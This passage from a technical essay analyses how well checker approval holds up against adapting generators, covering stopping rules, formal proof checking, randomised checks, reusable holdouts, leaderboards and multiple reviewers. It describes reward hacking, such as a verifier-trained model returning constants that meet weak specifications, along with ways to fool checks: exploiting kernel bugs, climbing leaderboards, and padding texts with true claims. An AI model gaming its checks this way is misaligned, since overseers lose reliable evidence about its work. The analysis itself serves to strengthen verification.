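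Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of the score's peak. The result is compatible with the proof about training records, because the text of the criteria contains information that the verdicts don't. The measure doesn't estimate *f*, but it can help a developer decide when to stop training.

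### A stopping rule for a generator that adapts

A generator can also adapt within a single task, by proposing something, seeing the checker's score and trying again. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a rule for when to accept a proposal from such a run. The rule limits the expected share of accepted proposals that are flawed, no matter how the generator responds to earlier scores.

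It relies on past runs in which a costlier check has labelled every round's proposal as sound or flawed. The main steps are:

1. Take the checker's latest scores in the new run. Estimate how much more common such scores were among sound proposals than among flawed ones at the same round of past runs. This is a likelihood ratio for a particular set of scores, where *L* is the ratio for an approval.
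2. Compare this ratio with the ratios of the past flawed proposals from that round. With *m* of them, the new proposal's evidence score is (*m* + 1) times its share of the total.
3. Accept the proposal if its evidence score is high enough.

Calculating the ratio separately for each round matters because the generator may get better at fooling the checker during the run. If high scores at round 20 often came from flawed proposals in earlier runs, the ratio at round 20 will be low, even if the same score was good evidence at round 1.

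Suppose there are 99 past flawed proposals whose ratios add up to 80, and the new proposal's ratio is 20. Its evidence score is 100 × 20/100 = 20. If the new proposal were also flawed, it would not differ systematically from the other 99, so on average it would get a hundredth of the total and a score of 1. The chance that a flawed proposal scores 300 or more is therefore at most 1 in 300. If a run has 30 rounds and the rule always demands 300, the chance of accepting any flawed proposal during the run is at most 30/300, or 10%. This limit holds even if the generator adapts within the run, because adding the chances gives a valid upper limit however the rounds depend on one another.

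The actual rule is a little more lenient when several proposals score well, but it can still be too strict to be useful. With 199 past runs, no evidence score can exceed 200. Hegazy and colleagues therefore replay the rule on a separate set of labelled runs and lower the threshold as far as the errors in those runs allow. A lower threshold can sometimes reduce the share of errors by letting in more sound proposals, so a setting that looks safe may sit between unsafe ones. Their procedure accepts only settings that would pass no matter what errors the new run contained.

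The limit averages over all runs, and a run that accepts nothing counts as having no errors. It therefore doesn't cap the posterior probability that an accepted proposal is flawed. If the rule may accept only one proposal per run and the limit is 10%, at most 10% of all runs end with a flawed acceptance. But if only half of the runs accept anything, up to 20% of the accepted proposals could be flawed.

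In a simulation, the checker gradually moved its highest scores from the right target to a neighbouring wrong one while the generator followed the scores. With the limit set at 10%, the average share of errors was 8.2%.

Hegazy and colleagues then tested the rule on protein design. Two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, designed proteins around a fixed fragment. Each attempted 300 targets, made from ten basic tasks, with 30 rounds per target. In each round after the first, the generator made four new designs and four variations on the previous round's best one. A fast program, ESMFold, predicted how each design would fold, and the best-scoring design became the round's proposal. A slower program, AlphaFold 3, supplied the labels.

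The researchers hid each run's labels in turn, then used 199 of the generator's other 299 runs to calculate the evidence scores and the remaining 100 to set the threshold. They tried limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and let the rule accept up to one, five or ten designs. The share of errors rose with the limit but changed little with the number of designs allowed. Higher limits also let the rule return more designs, so a user can accept somewhat lower reliability to get more of them.

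The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The protein test made this assumption easier to meet, because neither generator changed between runs and all the targets came from the same ten tasks. A generator that learns from one run to the next breaks the assumption. Suppose 50% of sound proposals and 1% of flawed ones used to get a certain score, a ratio of 50. If retraining raises the share of flawed proposals with that score to 40%, the true ratio falls to 1.25, but the rule still treats the score as strong evidence.

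The safest response is to label new runs after each change to the generator. In the protein study, a full replacement set would take 9,000 AlphaFold 3 checks per generator. Hegazy and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past runs that resemble the new ones, but nobody has worked out how to combine this with their threshold method. Wan and colleagues describe other methods that update their error margins as new labels arrive. These methods keep the error rate near its target in the long run, but they don't guarantee this over any limited period, such as the first weeks after a generator changes.

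### What does the audit count as sound?

Every estimate in this section depends on the audit being correct. In the protein study, a design counted as sound if AlphaFold 3's prediction met four numerical thresholds, which Hegazy and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. Nobody made the proteins to test them. A generator that learned to exploit errors shared by ESMFold and AlphaFold 3 would therefore appear to produce sound designs.

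Shared errors of this kind can inflate the estimate of *L*. After repackaging at *k* = 10 in the running example, *L* is 1.88. Suppose the auditors recognise every flawed proposal the reviewer rejected but miss half of those it approved. They would count 72% of approved proposals as sound, when the true figure is 45%, and estimate *L* at 2.8.

The criteria may also be incomplete. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong checker, judges who used the list of criteria preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without the list preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things. An audit would therefore have found an improvement only if the auditors used the list.

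Scientific peer review has the same difficulty, because researchers don't agree on what makes a study good. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica discusses automatic checks for signs of quality, such as whether a result is statistically significant or whether another team has replicated it. The value of such a check depends on which hidden quality it is meant to detect. For example, a significance test's false approval rate depends on whether a study counts as flawed when it gets the direction of an effect wrong or when the true effect is small compared with the noise.

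## What keeps approval informative against an adapting generator?

An adapting generator produces more of the flaws its reviewer misses, so the reviewer's average record can overstate its later performance. Aksu instead measures the false approval rate *f* on the wrong proposals that the reviewer is most likely to approve. If a reviewer approves at least 90% of sound proposals and at most 30% of proposals with any given kind of flaw, the likelihood ratio *L* can't fall below 3, whatever the generator learns.

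Stricter pass marks, costly signals, formal proofs, unpredictable checks, verdicts that reveal little, and additional reviewers can all lower this worst-case rate. Each takes more effort, rejects some sound proposals, or gives honest proposers less feedback.

### Formal proofs, and what they leave unchecked

A formal proof is detailed enough for a program to check every step. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks them. If the kernel has no errors, it never approves an invalid proof, so *f* is zero however hard the generator searches.

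Real kernels have errors. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that could make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one, and fixed another six days later. Exploiting either bug took a deliberately malicious program, so an honest mathematician was unlikely to do it by accident. A generator that searches for approvals is a greater danger. The person who found the first bug had help from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

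A more common problem is a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set has a highest point. If a translator swaps two parts of the formal statement, the result means only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function, because the two points can be the same. The kernel would accept a proof of this statement, even though it shows nothing about the original theorem.

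In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translating a statement into Lean changes its meaning. They gave 227 university-level statements to eight systems, including an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could test its work in Lean and revise it. Lean accepted 198 of the agent's translations as well formed. Two language models judged that 131 of these kept the original meaning, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the other 67 did not. At least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted had therefore changed the meaning. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check on meaning.

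Newer models seem to make far fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and accepted 83% of the statements for each. A further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did this review, so it was partly checking its own work.

Translation can also hide errors in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small error had stopped the translation from compiling, so the system corrected the error. If all 12 corrected steps then passed, *f* for the students' errors would be at least 0.10 (12 of 117), even with a perfect kernel.

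Verified software can likewise meet its specification, the formal statement of what it must do, without serving its purpose. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that a tool called IronSpec found ten specification errors in six verified systems, and that each error let an incorrect program pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained on a verifier's verdicts soon settled on short, repetitive programs. Some returned a constant that satisfied a weak specification, and others called an existing function that already contained the solution. These programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to pass them, but they didn't do the intended work.

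*DafnyCert* calls a specification weak if two programs that satisfy it can give different outputs for the same valid input. A specification that isn't weak in this sense can still be wrong, because it might require the same wrong output from every program.

A proof also guarantees nothing about the software around the part it covers. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes tests of a compression program that its developers had proved correct. The tests found one bug in the code that reads archives and another in the software that runs Lean programs.

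The main drawback of formal verification is the effort it takes. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that highly skilled engineers used to have to write specifications and proofs by hand. Language models now do some of this work, but when they write the specification too, the generator helps define the standard its own output must meet. Someone still has to check that the specification matches the goal.

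Proof checking also rejects sound claims that nobody has managed to prove. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic prover on 183 pairs of accepted translations, each pair from the same original statement. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 unresolved. Human reviewers had confirmed about 96% of the accepted translations they examined, so most of the unresolved pairs were probably equivalent too. Keeping *f* at zero therefore meant accepting a true approval rate *t* not much above 0.62.

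### Checks the generator can't foresee

When no perfect check exists, a reviewer can keep the generator from knowing which checks it will face. Suppose there are ten possible checks, and at least three of them catch each kind of flaw. If the reviewer always uses the same five, the generator can choose a flaw that only the other five catch, and *f* rises to 1. If the reviewer draws the checks at random after each submission, the generator's best option is a flaw that only three of the ten catch.

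One random check misses that flaw with probability 0.7. The chance that five different checks all miss it is

7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083.

The table gives the highest *f* that adaptation can produce and the corresponding *L*, if every sound proposal passes.

| Checks drawn at random | Highest *f* | Lowest *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 12 |
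| 7 | 0.008 | 120 |
| 8 | 0 | no limit |

The reviewer can publish all ten checks, since only the draw has to be unpredictable. Honest proposers can then run every check before they submit, so they lose little feedback.

The protection depends on the flaw that the fewest checks catch. If one kind of flaw passes all ten checks, adaptation can still raise *f* to 1. Adding checks can also weaken the protection. If the reviewer adds ten checks that all miss the hardest flaw to catch, the share of checks that catch it falls from 3 of 10 to 3 of 20, and the chance that five random checks miss it rises from 0.083 to 0.40.

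Resubmission also weakens the protection. If each attempt gets a new draw of five checks, a flawed proposal with a 0.083 chance of passing once has a 0.58 chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the reviewer has to limit attempts or count them.

More checks also mean more work and more wrong rejections. If each check independently rejects 2% of sound proposals, a draw of five rejects about 10% of them, which lowers *L* from 12 to 10.8.

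Sampling works less well on long texts, where a few false claims can hide among many true ones. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied a reviewer who checks a random sample of a text's claims and approves the text if all of them are true. Half of the texts were reliable, with no false claims, and the rest contained a fixed number of false ones. With two false claims and five checks, they got these results:

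| Claims in the text | Share of unreliable texts that passed | *L* | Posterior given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

The longer texts passed more often, and their approval proved less.

Bańka and Chudziak built the texts from claims in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labeled by whether evidence supports them. They used those labels as perfect checks of the sampled claims. A generator that knew about the sampling could raise its chance of approval by adding true claims and leaving the false ones in place. The experiment doesn't show that a generator would learn to do this, because no generator was adapting.

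The reviewer can check more claims or limit the length of texts. If unreliable texts contain two false claims each, keeping the posterior at 0.8 or higher requires checking half of the claims, which means 5 checks for a text of 10 claims and 40 for a text of 80. Keeping it at 0.9 or higher takes 7 and 53 checks. Sampling works better when errors are widespread. If a fifth of the claims in unreliable texts are false, five checks give a posterior of 0.82 for a text of 10 claims and 0.76 for a text of 80.

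### Verdicts that reveal little

A generator can adapt only to what it learns about the reviewer, so a reviewer can also protect *L* by revealing less. Methods for doing this come from data analysis, where analysts often set aside part of the data, called a holdout set, to test conclusions drawn from the rest. The first test is fair because the analyst hasn't seen the holdout data. After many tests, however, the analyst's choices may reflect chance patterns in the holdout set that don't hold beyond it.

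In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show that a holdout set can overstate a prediction rule's accuracy when the analyst also uses it to choose the rule's variables. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the label being predicted. The analyst kept variables that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, but its real accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

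Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout data. One version, Thresholdout, handles each question as follows:

1. It compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

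Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the truth, however the analyst picks the questions. The holdout set must be large enough for the budget and the number of questions. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number on which the training and holdout results clearly disagree can grow at most with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this second limit as a weakness and proposes an alternative.

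In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. It also let the analyst find a good prediction rule when 20 variables really were related to the label. The researchers used less cautious settings than their proof requires, so the simulation supports the method but doesn't test the guarantee.

The same research gives a way to limit *f* when a reviewer returns only yes or no. Suppose each flawed proposal, if chosen before the generator sees any verdicts, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing because of an accident in the hidden data. A generator that responds to verdicts could make a different proposal after each possible sequence of them, so the chance that its next flawed proposal passes is at most one in a million times the number of possible sequences. After 99 unrestricted verdicts there are 2⁹⁹ sequences, so the limit is useless. If the reviewer stops for good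 after the second approval, there are fewer than 10,000 sequences, and the chance is at most 1%.

Machine learning competitions face a similar problem. Participants predict hidden labels, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone can climb an ordinary leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The participant submits many random sets of labels, keeps those that score slightly better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the resulting submission scores well on the labels behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others.

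The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true score of the participant's best submission so far, even if every submission depends on earlier feedback. For *k* submissions and *n* hidden labels, the error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows with the square root of *k*. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can multiply that error by ten, but with 4,000 labels it raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 13%.

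Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, using 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The original competition had little overfitting to correct, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm. Their proof covers only the version with a fixed margin.

A participant with several accounts can collect more feedback than the Ladder is designed to give. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

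Both methods also reduce what honest participants learn. Suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels, and exactly one of the old and new submissions is right on 10% of them. The self-adjusting Ladder would then hide any improvement smaller than about half a percentage point. An engineer who relies on rejections to find real mistakes would lose even more if the reviewer stopped giving reasons.

Both guarantees cover only errors that come from a limited sample of data. They keep the score on hidden data close to the score on fresh data, but the score may reward the wrong thing. If reviewers approve confident nonsense, that nonsense will score well on fresh data too. Restricting feedback may still limit how quickly a generator finds this weakness.

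### When do additional reviewers help?

Requiring approval from several reviewers can make approval much stronger evidence. Aksu proves that their likelihood ratios multiply if their errors are independent given whether the proposal is sound. Three reviewers who each approve 90% of sound proposals and 30% of flawed ones have an *L* of 3 each. With independent errors, all three approve 73% of sound proposals and 2.7% of flawed ones, so their joint *L* is 27. With a prior of 0.30, one approval raises the probability of soundness to 0.56, and three raise it to 0.92.

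This takes three times as much reviewing and raises the share of sound proposals rejected from 10% to 27%. Each additional reviewer raises that share further. In Aksu's example, approval by all five independent reviewers, each with an *L* of 4, raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 0.55 to above 0.999. But each reviewer approves only 80% of sound proposals, so requiring all five to approve rejects about two thirds of them. That may be acceptable if the generator can easily produce another proposal, but not if the proposal is someone's only manuscript.

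The multiplication fails when reviewers make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, three reviewers who always agree have the same *L* as one. Aksu also proves that reviewers who rely on the same evidence, however many there are, cannot decide more accurately than the best use of that evidence allows. Even a correlation of 0.1 between reviewers makes the vote share of a thousand-member committee about as variable as that of ten independent members.

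Mistakes that reviewers share matter more when the generator adapts, because it can learn to produce the flaws that every reviewer misses. In the table, each of the three reviewers still misses 30% of flawed proposals before the generator adapts.

| What the three reviewers miss | Joint *f* before adaptation | Highest joint *f* after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes fresh random mistakes on every proposal | 0.027 | 0.027 |
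| Each always misses certain flaws, which overlap only by chance | 0.027 | 1 |
| Each always misses certain flaws, and all three miss the same ones | 0.30 | 1 |
| Each always misses certain flaws, with no overlap | 0 | 0 |

Tests done before adaptation can't distinguish the first two rows, and *L* is 27 in both. But in the second row, 2.7% of flawed proposals have flaws that all three reviewers always miss. A generator that makes only such proposals raises *f* to 1 and lowers *L* to 0.73. Aksu's multiplication rule still holds in the first row because the reviewers' errors remain independent on whichever flaw the generator chooses. In the last row, whenever one reviewer misses a flaw, the other two catch it. Someone choosing reviewers should therefore look for people or programs that catch the flaws the others miss, since independence on average isn't enough.

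Even in the second row, adding reviewers delays the loss. Under the earlier reweighting formula, feedback makes approved proposals *k* times as likely relative to rejected ones. *L* for the three reviewers then falls to 4.4 at *k* = 10 and 1.4 at *k* = 100. For one of them alone, *L* falls to 1.2 and 1.02 at the same values of *k*.

A second language model may add little as a check on the first. Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the second judge removed only 1.3%. Most of the accepted translations were probably right, so this agreement doesn't prove that the two models miss the same errors. But Zhang and colleagues cite other research that found correlated errors between language models, and they don't treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

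Differently built reviewers can expose errors that a single one would miss. Programmers have written several separate kernels for checking Lean proofs, and Lean hosts a site for them, because a disagreement between two kernels means at least one has a bug. The bug that Lean fixed on 28 July 2026 did not affect nanoda, one of the separate checkers. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and one researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit both. If each bug were rare in ordinary proofs, a proof would be very unlikely to trigger both by accident. But someone who knows about both can write a proof that triggers them together, so multiplying the two probabilities would understate the risk. An extra checker still makes such an attack harder, because the false proof has to get past that one too.
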